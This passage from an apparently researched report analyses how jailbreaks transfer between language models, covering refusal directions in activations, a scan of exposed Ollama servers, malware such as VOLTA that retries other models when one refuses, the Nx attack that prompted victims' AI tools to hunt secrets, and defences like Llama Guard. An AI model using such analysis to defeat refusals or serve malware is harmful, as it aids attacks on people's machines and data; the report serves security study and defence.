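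Yet adding almost any of the 11 directions made the three models in the study refuse most requests, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds eliminated between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals, depending on the model, but removing one calculated from a single kind usually eliminated far fewer. Joad and colleagues conclude that different refusals share a common core but also have features of their own.

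That reading seems fair, although some details are hard to reconcile. According to the paper's text, refusals on safety grounds collapse after removing the main safety direction, but its results table shows that removing it eliminated only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals across the whole test.

Needless refusals seem to be the least uniform. In Maskey, Dras and Naseem's *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing a single direction from Llama 3.1 8B cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%. The directions associated with wrongly refusing harmless tasks, such as translating an alarming sentence, varied by task and only partly overlapped with this main one. Removing the main direction therefore reduced needless refusals less than justified ones. This partial separation may help explain why over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated in the benchmark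 comparisons.

Recognising harm and refusing may also be separate processes. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses. A jailbreak could therefore suppress the refusal without removing the activity that marks the request as harmful. Harmless fine-tuning had a similar effect in the *DataShield* experiment. *Minionese* also reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal.

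*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) gives some idea of how much of refusal a single direction fails to explain. Adding text to the end of requests made eight models refuse more often. Counteracting the refusal direction then reversed 41% of the increase in a Llama model and 92% in two others. Random directions of the same size changed the refusal rate by at most 2 percentage points, so the refusal direction clearly matters, but in some models it accounts for less than half of the effect.

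The most negative result comes from *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which removed the refusal direction from five models. Refusal of harmful requests fell in three of them but rose in the other two, from 78% to 94% in Qwen3 14B and from 66% to 100% in Gemma 3 27B. The apparent conflict with the 2024 finding may come from how the two studies chose their directions. Arditi and colleagues accepted a direction only if removing it barely changed the model's replies to harmless requests, and only one of the five directions in the new study passed that check. Directions from other layers would have passed for Qwen and Llama, but none of those examined did for Gemma or Mistral, so the original method may not work on every newer model.

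Together, these studies suggest that most models have a dominant refusal direction and several weaker refusal mechanisms. Quite different jailbreaks can therefore have a similar effect, but a jailbreak that suppresses the dominant direction in one model won't necessarily do so in another.

### Measuring how alike two models are

Activations are hard to compare across models. One model may have 2,000 activations per token and another 4,000, and even when the numbers match, the 17th activation in one model has no particular connection to the 17th in the other. Angell and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing which requests have similar activations within each model.

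They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, about four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the nearest activations and drew a link to each. They then defined the similarity of two models as

similarity = (number of links found in both models) / (number of links found in either model)

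The calculation is easier to follow with four prompts and one nearest neighbour each:

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model 1 | Nearest neighbour in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: a recipe for bread | B | B |
| B: a recipe for cake | A | A |
| C: a fault in a program | D | D |
| D: a spreadsheet formula | C | B |

Both models have the links A to B, B to A, and C to D. Model 1 also has D to C, and model 2 also has D to B, so there are five different links in all. Three of the five are shared, so the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6.

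In the real study, scores above 0.5 were rare. A score of 0.5 means two models agree on two-thirds of the neighbours, whereas neighbours chosen at random would score about 0.005. Because the prompts were harmless, the score measures how a model organises ordinary text and doesn't depend directly on what it refuses.

Angell and colleagues compared these similarity scores with their jailbreak test, which measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. Highly similar models always shared weaknesses, but dissimilar models sometimes did too, so only a high score is very informative.

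The relationship was much stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Most laptops run smaller models, so similarity is a less reliable guide on the machines an intruder is most likely to find.

The evidence is also narrower than the study's 380 ordered pairs suggest. Averaging the two directions of each pair leaves 190 comparisons, which are not independent because each model appears in 19 of them. The most similar models may well be closely related, such as successive Llama releases of the same size. Such models share a developer, much of their training data and probably much of their safety training, and any of these, rather than similar representations, could cause the shared weaknesses.

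When Angell and colleagues made two models more alike, jailbreaks transferred better between them, which supports the view that similarity helps cause transfer. But their method changed a model's replies as well as its activations, so the experiment doesn't show which change improved transfer.

### Same behaviour, different internals

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that two models can give identical replies while having different activations. Any text jailbreak will then work equally well on both. This argument seems at first to contradict Angell and colleagues.

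In the two-number example, imagine a second model in which every point is rotated 90 degrees around (0, 0), so its refusal direction is (−3, 4) instead of (4, 3). If the rest of the model is rotated to match, it still refuses the same requests. Now suppose someone could shift the activations directly by (−2.4, −1.8). In the first model, this moves a request 3 units away from refusal. In the second, it has no effect on refusal because the shift is at right angles to the new refusal direction.

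Experiments were broadly consistent with this reasoning. Attacks that fed numbers directly into a model, in place of text, almost never transferred between models from different developers. The same attacks transferred consistently among 13 versions of one small Llama model. These versions had been fine-tuned on three datasets, and their activations had stayed closely aligned. Text jailbreaks transferred between separately built models much more often, though their success rate on a new model ranged from 0% to 100%. The rate appeared to be higher when the source and target were built on the same underlying language model.

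The result for the 13 Llama versions suggests that ordinary fine-tuning leaves much of a model's internal organisation in place, which is relevant to the many altered copies that people download. The result doesn't cover heavier retraining, and an intruder whose software can only send text can't use attacks on activations.

The two accounts conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Turning every point by the same angle doesn't change the distances between points, so each request keeps its nearest neighbours. Angell and colleagues' measure would therefore give the original model and its turned copy a perfect similarity score of 1, although their refusal directions are at right angles. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues show that text jailbreaks can transfer between models that don't share coordinates, but they don't show that this holds when the models organise requests in completely different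 ways. Their argument could still help explain why some pairs with low similarity scores shared weaknesses, since those models may have behaved alike despite being organised differently.

### Three explanations for shared weaknesses

Angell and colleagues think that models share weaknesses because they represent text in similar ways. If two models represent a disguised harmful request much like ordinary harmless ones, both are likely to answer it. They cite a hypothesis that models converge on similar representations even when their training differs. If that is true, jailbreaks would transfer more widely as models improve.

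A more familiar explanation is that safety training fails to generalise beyond the forms of request it covered. If different developers train on similar examples, their models will have similar gaps.

There is good evidence for such gaps, since refusal that a model has learned in one setting often fails to carry over to another. *Behavior Beyond Text* gave the five models harmful requests first as plain chat and then with access to tools, such as functions for sending money or retrieving medical records. Of the requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to unsafe tool use. Activity along the refusal direction was also lower with tools in four of the five models. Restoring it to its chat level stopped the unsafe tool use in 13% to 34% of cases for four models and in 90% for Gemma, though the models mostly stopped using the tools altogether instead of using them safely.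 The wording of the requests also changed when tools were added, so the tools may not be the whole cause.

Angell and colleagues argue that poor generalisation can't be the full explanation, because making models more alike increased transfer even though the process used none of the target's replies to harmful requests. This is a reasonable argument that gaps in safety training aren't the only cause, but it is less convincing as an argument that they are unimportant. Safety training may fail to cover a disguised request because the model represents that request as harmless, in which case the two explanations describe the same failure at different levels.

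The third possibility is that models share weaknesses because they learned from similar text. Developers draw on similar public sources, and some train on the answers of other companies' models, as Vicuna's developers did with ChatGPT. Chang and colleagues tested this possibility most directly, in a study of 150 small models. Models from separate pretraining runs shared weaknesses almost as much when their data differed as when it was the same.

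Even when two runs used the same data, starting values and order of examples, the correlation between which jailbreaks worked on the resulting models was 0.844, far below the 0.984 for two models made from a single run. The choice of data did account for about half of the variation in how often a model complied overall, though the margin of error was wide (12% to 70%).

These results count against a strong version of the third explanation, in which models need the same data to share weaknesses, but they don't rule out a weaker one. The 25 collections of data may still have had much in common, and a model trained on truly different text might behave differently. All 150 models also had the same architecture, and nearly all the comparisons used the same safety training, either of which could explain why the correlation stayed so high when the data changed. In a smaller check, the researchers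 replaced the safety data and found that separate pretraining runs still differed by about as much. But they don't report comparing models trained on the old safety data with models trained on the new, which would be needed to measure how much shared safety training contributes.

Chang and colleagues' results also suggest that shared weaknesses tend to be general. All their models tended to refuse the plainest harmful requests and to comply when the requests were disguised in the strongest ways. When they subtracted the average strength of each disguise and the average difficulty of each request, separate pretraining runs looked much less alike. Which disguise worked for which request depended largely on the individual run.

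### A model from an unfamiliar family

These explanations overlap, since similar data could produce similar representations, and those could in turn leave similar gaps in safety training. But they lead to different expectations about a model from a family that nobody has tested:

| Explanation | When the unfamiliar model should share known weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Similar representations | When it organises text much as the known models do; otherwise it could go either way |
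| Safety training that fails to generalise | When its developer's safety examples leave the same gaps, even if the model is very different inside |
| Overlapping training data | When it learned from similar text or from another model's answers |

A model's family name isn't enough to tell whether any of these conditions hold. A new company may have trained its model on the same web pages and public safety examples as other developers, and an established developer may change its safety training between versions.

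An unusual architecture doesn't guarantee unusual internals either. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different parts of a text. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) compared transformers such as Llama 3.1 8B with models that work differently, including Falcon-Mamba 7B, which has no attention. They looked for a rotation to line up one model's activations with another's, like the 90-degree turn in the example above.

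After the rotation, a detector of harmful requests trained on a transformer also worked on Falcon-Mamba. Accuracy here is the chance that the detector gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. On an especially hard category of requests left out of the training, the transferred detector's accuracy was 0.75, compared with 0.78 for Falcon-Mamba's own. Deliberately pairing the wrong requests when calculating the rotation lowered accuracy to 0.33, which is worse than guessing. The transfer therefore depended on a real correspondence between the models.

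The correspondence also extended to refusal. Removing a refusal direction carried over from another model raised attack success about as much as removing the model's own, although the effect was weaker in RWKV-6, another model with an unusual design. This is fairly strong evidence that very different architectures can learn similar representations of harm and refusal. But Bosco and Srinivasan didn't measure whether jailbreaks written for one architecture succeed on another. They also had access to both models' activations, which an intruder sending text to an unknown model wouldn't have.

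Most of the evidence therefore suggests that an unfamiliar model will share at least some general weaknesses with well-known ones, particularly if its developer used ordinary data and ordinary safety training. How many it shares is much harder to predict. None of these studies used a theory of transfer to predict which jailbreaks would work on a new model family and then tested the prediction, so an intruder with only one prepared jailbreak would still be guessing whether it would work.

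## What scans and incidents show

Criminals who use language models nearly always choose the model themselves. No criminal case documented by late 2026 depended on an unknown open-weight model that the attacker found on a victim's machine. The best data on what such an attacker might find comes from a scan of model servers left open to the internet. Most of the evidence on refusal in attacks comes from two university prototypes and one large theft of passwords.

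### A scan of exposed servers

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but an owner can make it reachable from elsewhere by changing one setting. It doesn't ask for a password by default, so anyone who finds an exposed server can use its models. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports that a 293-day search with Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries.

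Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2. The order was the same whether the researchers counted servers, sightings or the days on which each server appeared. That is reassuring because about 13% of the servers accounted for nearly 76% of the sightings, while 36% appeared only once.

The servers also stored their models in similar formats. Of the observed quantisations, 72% were 4-bit, and one 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, appeared on 48% of servers. Models with 8 billion to 14 billion parameters were the most common, and smaller ones were nearly as common.

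At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, had system prompts that removed the model's safety instructions. The researchers could see only some of the prompts. The count also excludes uncensored models, so the share of servers that would refuse very little could be much higher.

### How concentration helps an attacker

An attacker with one prepared jailbreak cares about its average success across all the machines they might reach. If *pᵢ* is the share of those machines that run model *i*, and *sᵢ* is how often the jailbreak works on that model, then

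average success = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jailbreak works 60% of the time on three models and 20% of the time on all others. If those three models run on 15% of machines, the average success rate is 26%. If they run on 75% of machines, it is 50%. In the second case, an attacker who prepares for those three models is prepared for most machines, even without knowing which model each one runs.

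The popularity of the Q4_K_M compression format also helps attackers. Kadadekar and Kaya each found that models compressed this way refused much as the originals did, so an attacker who has tested a jailbreak on the original release has a fair idea of how well it will work on the compressed copy.

SentinelLABS calls this concentration a monoculture and warns that one flaw in how the common models process text could affect many servers at once. This is a prediction, since the researchers didn't test any jailbreaks. The prediction is more plausible for copies of one release than for a whole family, because Al Hasan and Biswas found large differences within Llama. The scan also dates from 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since.

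Many servers had more than one model. The most common combination was Llama with Qwen2, found on 40,694 servers, or 52% of those with several families. That implies about 78,000 servers, or 45% of the total, had models from at least two families. If one model on such a server refuses a request, an attacker can try another, so the server's overall strictness depends on its most permissive model.

### Why exposed servers are not a random sample

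The scan could find only servers whose owners had opened them to the internet, deliberately or by mistake. It missed everyone who kept Ollama's default setting, which probably includes most people with a model on their laptop. It also missed models that run in other programs, such as those that come with web browsers.

People who open a server to the internet may have different needs from people who run a model privately. Large cloud companies hosted 32% of the exposed servers, and a cloud server can run models that wouldn't fit on a laptop. Another 32% were on telecom and residential networks. Under a different classification, 56% of the servers were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. SentinelLABS couldn't classify 16% to 19% of the servers.

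The total may be too high. A home connection's internet address can change, so one computer could be counted as several, which might partly explain why so many servers appeared only once. Some of the servers may also have been decoys that security companies set up to attract attackers.

The finding about compression probably applies to private machines as well. Q4_K_M was the most common format in every kind of network SentinelLABS examined, from universities and large cloud companies to homes, and people use it because it saves memory. The ranking of model families is less certain to apply. Someone choosing a model for private use may well pick from the same popular downloads, but a company that builds a model into its software chooses for all its users.

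### Who chose the model

The known cases differ most in who decided which model the attack would use:

| Case | What it was | Who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG, July 2025 | Malware in real use | Its authors |
| PromptLock, August 2025 | University prototype | Its authors |
| Nx compromise, August 2025 | Criminal theft of passwords and keys | The victims, from three commercial tools |
| SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026 | Worm with its AI component switched off | Probably the victims, had it run |
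| Toronto worm, June 2026 | University prototype | Its authors |
| Tool on a stranger's Ollama server, June 2026 | Attack software in development, purpose unclear | Its operator, who requested models by name |
| Tool caught by Symantec's decoy, summer 2026 | Attack software looking for open AI services | Whoever owned the service |
| CLOSEDQUORUM, September 2026 | Malware, not confirmed in use | Its authors |
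| VOLTA, autumn 2026 | Malware, number of victims unknown | Its authors |

Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) describes LAMEHUG, reported by Ukraine's computer emergency response team, as the earliest known malware with AI built in. Akamai's *What We Do in the Shadow (AI)* explains that the malware obtained commands from a model on Hugging Face while it ran. Its developers could therefore test their requests on that model beforehand.

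Later malware developers have planned for refusals by using several models. Cisco's Talos discovered CLOSEDQUORUM, which prompts DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini for its next step and takes the most common answer. Talos also discovered VOLTA, which sends a victim's stolen data to Claude Opus 4.6 to identify which parts are worth the most money. According to Help Net Security's *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data* (2026), the malware checks each reply for signs of refusal. If Claude refuses, VOLTA tries Kimi K2 and then Gemini 2.5 Flash. TechRadar's *This new Windows malware steals all your data* reports that if all three fail, VOLTA sends the attacker the raw data.

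It isn't clear how well either program works in practice. Talos couldn't confirm that anyone had used CLOSEDQUORUM, because the copy it found had placeholders instead of passwords for the AI services. SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote* adds that refusals, usage limits and closed accounts could slow or stop such an attack. Talos didn't say where it had found VOLTA or how many computers VOLTA had infected.

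Criminals have a reason to put up with these risks because hosted models are more capable than anything they are likely to find on a laptop. Talos also studied chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers mostly used closed models and easily got around the models' safeguards.

### PromptLock and the tasks that met no refusal

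PromptLock was a prototype from New York University that security researchers first reported in August 2025 as ransomware, malware that locks or steals a victim's files and demands payment. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* identifies PromptLock's model as the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss, which the program reached through Ollama.

Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), who built it, tested both the 20-billion- and 120-billion-parameter versions in *Ransomware 3.0*. They suggest that future malware might look for a model on the victim's own machine, but in their experiments both models ran on a server they had set up.

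Without a jailbreak, both models did most of the tasks in most of the runs. The main exception was a task involving sensitive files, which the larger model often refused. Each model attempted that task ten times on each of three kinds of computer. The larger model succeeded 2, 1 and 4 times, or 7 out of 30 overall, and the smaller model succeeded 9, 10 and 9 times, or 28 out of 30.

This suggests that when a task looks ordinary out of context, refusal offers less protection than it seems to. Listing files or summarising a document is normal work for a language model, and the request itself may not reveal that it is part of an attack. CAISI saw something similar in its exploit tests of GLM-5.2, and most of the Oak Ridge code was also routine.

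The same developer released the two versions of gpt-oss together, yet one did a task in nearly every run and the other in fewer than a quarter. An intruder who knew only that a machine had gpt-oss on it couldn't have predicted whether the model would do the task. An ordinary owner is more likely to have the smaller version, since its file is about 14 GB and the larger one's is about 65 GB.

The study can't show how often other models would refuse the same work. Raz and colleagues chose gpt-oss partly because it could write working code in the programming language they needed. A model with 3 or 4 billion parameters might comply just as readily and produce code that doesn't run.

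### The worm that brought its own model

An attacker can also avoid the uncertainty of relying on an unknown model by bringing one along. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It used an unaltered open-weight model from 2025, which the researchers don't name. The worm could install this model on any computer it took over, provided the graphics processor was powerful enough. Copies on weaker machines sent their requests to the stronger ones.

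The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and let it run for a week each time. On average, it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. They report the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher percentage seems to come from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm correctly identified.

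The conditions favoured the worm, because the researchers had given every machine at least one weakness and installed no antivirus software or other active defences. In the main trials, the worm also used a shared pool of graphics processors and didn't have to install the model. When the researchers tested installation separately, the worm copied itself to a new machine and set up the model there in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

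Guan and colleagues call refusals by commercial AI services "structurally irrelevant" to such a worm, since it doesn't use those services. Refusals by the worm's own model could still have stopped it, because nobody had removed the model's safety alignment, but they don't seem to have mattered much. The researchers attribute 66% of the failed break-ins to faulty code and 25% to difficulty locating the weakness, which leaves about 9% for all other causes, including any refusals. It isn't clear how much persuasion the model needed, because the researchers deliberately withheld much of the design.

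Because the researchers chose the model, this result reveals little about how an unknown one would behave. It does show that an attacker with enough computing power does not need to rely on the victim's model. However, the worm's model needed a processor with 80 GB of memory, and copying a large model onto someone's machine is easier to notice than using one already there. The researchers did not try to hide the worm's activity.

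### When the victims chose the AI tool

The Nx compromise of August 2025 is the clearest criminal case of attackers using whatever AI their victims already had. Nx is a program that developers use to build software, with millions of downloads a week. Attackers published malicious versions of it that stole passwords and access keys. The malware also checked for three AI tools, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and prompted any it found to search for files that might contain secrets.

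These tools run on developers' computers but send their requests to closed models on company servers, so the Nx attack didn't involve local open-weight models. But much like the intruder in the Oak Ridge scenario, the attackers had to write one request in advance without knowing which of the tools, if any, would receive it.

The tools refused at different rates. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, found that Claude refused almost a quarter of requests. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. Wiz doesn't give a refusal rate for Gemini, so the size of the difference is unknown. Safety's *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* also found that success depended on whether the victim had Claude or Gemini. The attackers changed the prompt's wording during the attack, which makes the tools harder to compare.

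In one of these changes, the attackers added a claim that was probably meant to make the request look legitimate, but Wiz linked it to more refusals. With a fixed attack, nobody can correct such a mistake on machines that have already received it.

Refusal wasn't the main reason the AI searches failed, although early reports gave that impression. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025) found that of 366 computers on which the malware had targeted an AI tool, only 95 (26%) produced the list of files the attackers wanted. GitGuardian, which specialises in detecting leaked passwords, suggested that many of the tools had refused, and some had explicitly done so. But if a quarter of the 366 had refused, as Wiz's figure for Claude would suggest, refusals would account for only about 92 of the 271 failures.

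Wiz also found many mundane problems. Some victims' accounts had run out of credit or weren't logged in, and some tools stopped to ask for permission. Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and found nothing sensitive. Gemini's default settings limit which folders it can search, and this blocked almost a quarter of the requests to it, about the same share as Claude refused.

The AI search added little to the theft. Wiz found fewer than 100 different working passwords and keys in the 20,000 files that the malware had taken. GitGuardian counted 2,349 different secrets in the stolen data as a whole, and about half still worked when it checked. Most of the damage came from conventional code that collected passwords and keys without using a model.

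### Using strangers' servers

Security companies call the theft of access to someone else's AI model "LLMjacking". It is the closest current practice to using a model that a stranger chose. Some attackers use a model without breaking into the computer that runs it, because the owner has left the model open to anyone.

The most relevant case involves a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the decoy received the complete instructions of a tool that looks for unprotected AI services and uses them to plan and carry out attacks. These services may be private servers running open-weight models or company gateways to commercial ones. The tool's request included a jailbreak apparently written mainly for commercial models.

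This shows that at least one group was willing to send a general-purpose jailbreak to a model it hadn't identified. It is no evidence that the jailbreak works, because the decoy had no real model behind it.

*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company Sysdig saw someone use an exposed Ollama server to run a tool for finding and exploiting weaknesses in other computers. The tool requested at least seven models by name. Three were commercial models that Ollama doesn't offer, and four were open-weight, including an uncensored Llama 3.3 70B. The operator evidently wanted particular models rather than whatever the server had.

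It may not have been criminal either, apart from the unauthorised use of the server. All the tool's targets were on private networks, and most were practice systems that the operator seems to have built. Clark writes that the purpose is unclear and doesn't report how often the models refused.

Attackers can survey these servers first to learn which model each one runs, so that they no longer face an unknown model. Enterprise Security Tech's *Attackers Are Quietly Mapping the AI Stack* reports that a decoy Ollama server recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. One of the two campaigns behind these sessions systematically catalogued exposed models.

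### Models on the victim's own machine

Only one of the known criminal programs contains code for using an open-weight model on the victim's computer. SANDWORM_MODE, a worm that spread through packages for software developers in early 2026, has a component for rewriting parts of the worm with a local copy of Ollama, presumably to make it harder to recognise. Sonatype's *SANDWORM_MODE* treats this as a sign that criminals are experimenting with local models. But SC Media reports that the component was completely disabled in the samples researchers examined, so no local model received a request that it could comply with or refuse.

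Refusal might not have been much of an obstacle anyway. Programmers often ask models to rewrite code, and such a request needn't mention what the code is for. Whether a small model could rewrite the worm without breaking it would probably have mattered more.

The other examples come from researchers, namely the Oak Ridge team and the security company Dreadnode. Dreadnode built a tool that uses a model on the victim's machine, and the newsletter Import AI describes the tool as "very much a prototype". These examples show that the approach is possible, but not that criminals have found it worth using.

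There could be criminal cases that nobody has noticed, since requests to a model on a private laptop may leave no record that anyone checks. Clark makes a similar point about exposed servers, which their owners usually don't monitor. However, Talos looks for traces of AI in the malware itself, including prompts, and malware written for a local model would often contain prompts too. Its search goes back to July 2025, and the programs it has named so far, CLOSEDQUORUM and VOLTA, both use commercial models that the malware's developers chose.

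## How much ignorance protects, compared with other defences

Nobody has documented a criminal attack that had to get past an unknown local model's refusals, so estimates of how much an attacker's ignorance of the model protects its owner must rely on laboratory results. These suggest that ignorance protects the owner very little if the attacker can adapt, and somewhat more if the attack is fixed. Which model the owner has matters far more than whether the attacker knows what it is.

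### Four ways to cope with an unknown model

Oesch and colleagues list four ways for malware authors to cope with a model they can't choose. They don't measure the drawbacks of these methods, but the main ones are easy to infer.

| Response | What it costs the attacker | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| A separate jailbreak for each model | The work of preparing many jailbreaks and keeping them current | A check of which models are installed, and more text for a scanner to recognise |
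| One general jailbreak | A lower success rate on many models | Refused requests, if anyone logs them |
| Ordinary malicious code when the jailbreak fails | The main advantage of using the victim's model | The code itself, which a scanner may recognise |
| Attacking only machines with known weak models | Most of the potential victims | The search for those machines |

Falling back on ordinary code exposes the attacker most of these, because the malicious code has to be in the file from the start, whether or not the jailbreak works, which gives an ordinary scanner something to match. A refusal that doesn't stop the attack can still push the attacker back to methods that security products already look for. Attacking only models known to be weak is practical on servers exposed to the internet, which anyone can survey, but much less so on private laptops.

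### What the attacker loses by not knowing

A short formula gives the most an attacker can gain from having a jailbreak for each model instead of a general one. Let p(m) be the share of machines that run model m, and s(j, m) the success rate of method j on that model. An attacker who knows the model can use the best method for it. One who doesn't know has to use the same method everywhere, and does best with the one that has the highest average. The cost of ignorance is the difference:

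cost = Σₘ p(m) · maxⱼ s(j, m) − maxⱼ Σₘ p(m) · s(j, m)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models are equally common. Method 1 works 80% of the time on model X and 20% on model Y, while method 2 works 50% of the time on X and 60% on Y. An attacker who knows the model uses method 1 on X and method 2 on Y, averaging 70% success. An attacker who doesn't know the model does best by always using method 2, which averages 55%, so ignorance lowers the success rate by 15 percentage points. If one method were better on both models, the attacker would use it either way, and ignorance would make no difference, even if X were far easier to jailbreak than Y.

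Cisco's tests, in which an automated attacker revised its requests after each reply, allow an estimate of how much ignorance protects. Chang and colleagues report success rates for five conversational techniques on eight open-weight models. If the models are equally common, the techniques average 65.7% (A), 65.4% (B), 65.1% (C), 63.7% (D) and 61.7% (E). The table compares A with the technique that worked best on each model.

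| Model | Best technique for that model | Technique A |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.3% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Phi-4 | 60.7% | 49.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 50.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.6% | 30.6% |
| Average | 68.7% | 65.7% |

Not knowing the model therefore lowers the attacker's success rate by about 3 points, whereas overall attack success rates in the same conversations differ by 67 points between models. The loss is comparatively small because all five techniques work well on the same models and poorly on the others. Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20B account for nearly three-quarters of it.

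Some of these eight models are more common on real computers than others, but this hardly changes the result. An attacker who chose at random among three of the techniques, in suitable proportions, would lose less than 5 points on each model compared with the best technique for that model. The best single technique does at least as well on average as any random mixture, so an attacker who used it would also lose less than 5 points on average by not knowing which of the eight models was running, however common each one is.

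Even the 3 points may be an overestimate, because the highest of five measured rates is often partly due to chance. If each model had 499 conversations, or about 100 per technique, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 5 points. The true figure could be close to zero.

### Why a fixed attack loses more

This estimate applies only to attacks that adapt. An adaptive attacker learns about the model from each reply, so knowing the model in advance helps less. A fixed attack doesn't change in response to replies, so it fails if it doesn't suit the model.

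Xu and colleagues tested five methods that need no feedback from the target, and the same formula applies to their results for five open-weight models. The best method for each model succeeds 73.2% of the time on average, and the best single method 64.9%, so ignorance lowers the attacker's success rate by about 8 points. That is nearly three times the Cisco figure, although the models differ much less here (by 23 points).

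Choosing the wrong method would hurt this attacker even more. The five methods' averages range from 35.8% to 64.9%, whereas Cisco's techniques were within 4 points of each other. For an attacker with a fixed attack, knowing how methods generally compare, which is public, is therefore more useful than knowing which model is on the machine.

Xu and colleagues also measured how evenly each of their 13 methods succeeded across ten models, five of them open-weight. If αᵢ is a method's success rate on model *i*, the concentration index is

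C = Σᵢ (αᵢ / Σₖ αₖ)²

A method that works equally well on all ten models scores 0.1, and one that works on only one model scores 1. The 13 methods scored between 0.11 and 0.16, so most are fairly general. A method that worked equally well on six to nine of the models and failed on the rest would score about the same.

A finished prompt transfers less well than the method that produced it, because some methods refine each prompt on a particular model. The success rate of Xu and colleagues' finished prompts fell by about 24 points on new models. The drop may not be due only to ignorance of the target, since the new models may have been harder to jailbreak anyway. Still, testing finished prompts comes closer than testing methods to the situation of an intruder whose software carries one prepared jailbreak.

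The Oak Ridge intruder may find it hard to adapt. Cisco's attacker was a hosted language model. Software on a victim's machine would have to contact a similar model, which would make it less stealthy, or rely on cruder rules. So ignorance probably lowers the intruder's success rate by more than 3 points, though no experiment has measured how much more.

### Choosing a model that refuses

An owner can gain much more protection from using a stricter model than from keeping the model's identity secret. In Cisco's conversations, replacing Mistral Large 2 with GPT-OSS-20B would cut the jailbreak success rate by 53 points, about 18 times as much as keeping the identity secret would. For single prompts, the same change would cut it by about 16 points.

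Newer models aren't necessarily stricter. Xu and colleagues describe a qualitative leap in resistance among recent models, but in their results only closed models show it. Four closed models from their newer group had average attack success rates between 16.8% and 35.1%. The five open-weight models ranged from 41.6% to 61.9%, and the two most recent, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were among the easiest to jailbreak. Filters run by the companies may explain part of the difference.

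The advice is also useless to people who didn't choose their model, such as those whose web browser came with one.

### Reminders and filters

Owners can also add protection to the model they have. Xu and colleagues tested five such defences against their 13 attack methods on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They report a defence success rate, the share of successful jailbreaks that a defence eliminates:

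defence success rate = (α − α_d) / α

Here α is the attack success rate without the defence and α_d is the rate with it. Cutting the attack success rate from 60% to 15% gives a defence success rate of 75%. The table averages the results over the 13 methods.

| Defence | What it does | Mistral | Llama | Extra memory | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reminder | Adds safety instructions to the system prompt | 31% | 91% | None | 1.4 s |
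| Llama Guard | Uses a second model to check the prompt | 69% | 58% | 15.3 GB | 0.8 s |
| Hidden State Guard | Checks the prompt through a model's activations | 88% | 92% | 5.9 GB | 3.2 s |
| Circuit Breaker | Trains the model to break off harmful answers | 71% | 77% | None | 0.2 s |
| Aligner | Uses a second model to rewrite the reply | 45% | 39% | 5.9 GB | 29.7 s |

The safety reminder uses almost no extra resources and works very well on Llama, but on Mistral it eliminated less than a third of the jailbreaks, and none for two of the methods. Xu and colleagues think Mistral's safety alignment is too weak for the reminder to build on. If so, reminders are least effective on weakly aligned models, which need the most protection.

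Hidden State Guard did best overall. It eliminated at least 96% of successful jailbreaks for 11 of the 13 methods, but only 20% to 49% for the other two, one of which works through conversation.

Memory use and delay are serious problems for home users. Llama Guard would take up nearly six times as much memory as the 4-bit version of the small Gemma 3 model. Aligner would add half a minute to each reply.

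Filters vary widely in quality. Du, Fang and colleagues, whose own defence is discussed below, tested defences against five kinds of attack that search for suffixes. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 53% of the time on average. Llama Guard reduced that to about 26%, and a newer filter, WildGuard, reduced it almost to zero but needed about 29 GB of memory. A much simpler filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. It caught many nonsense suffixes but did nothing against some attacks.

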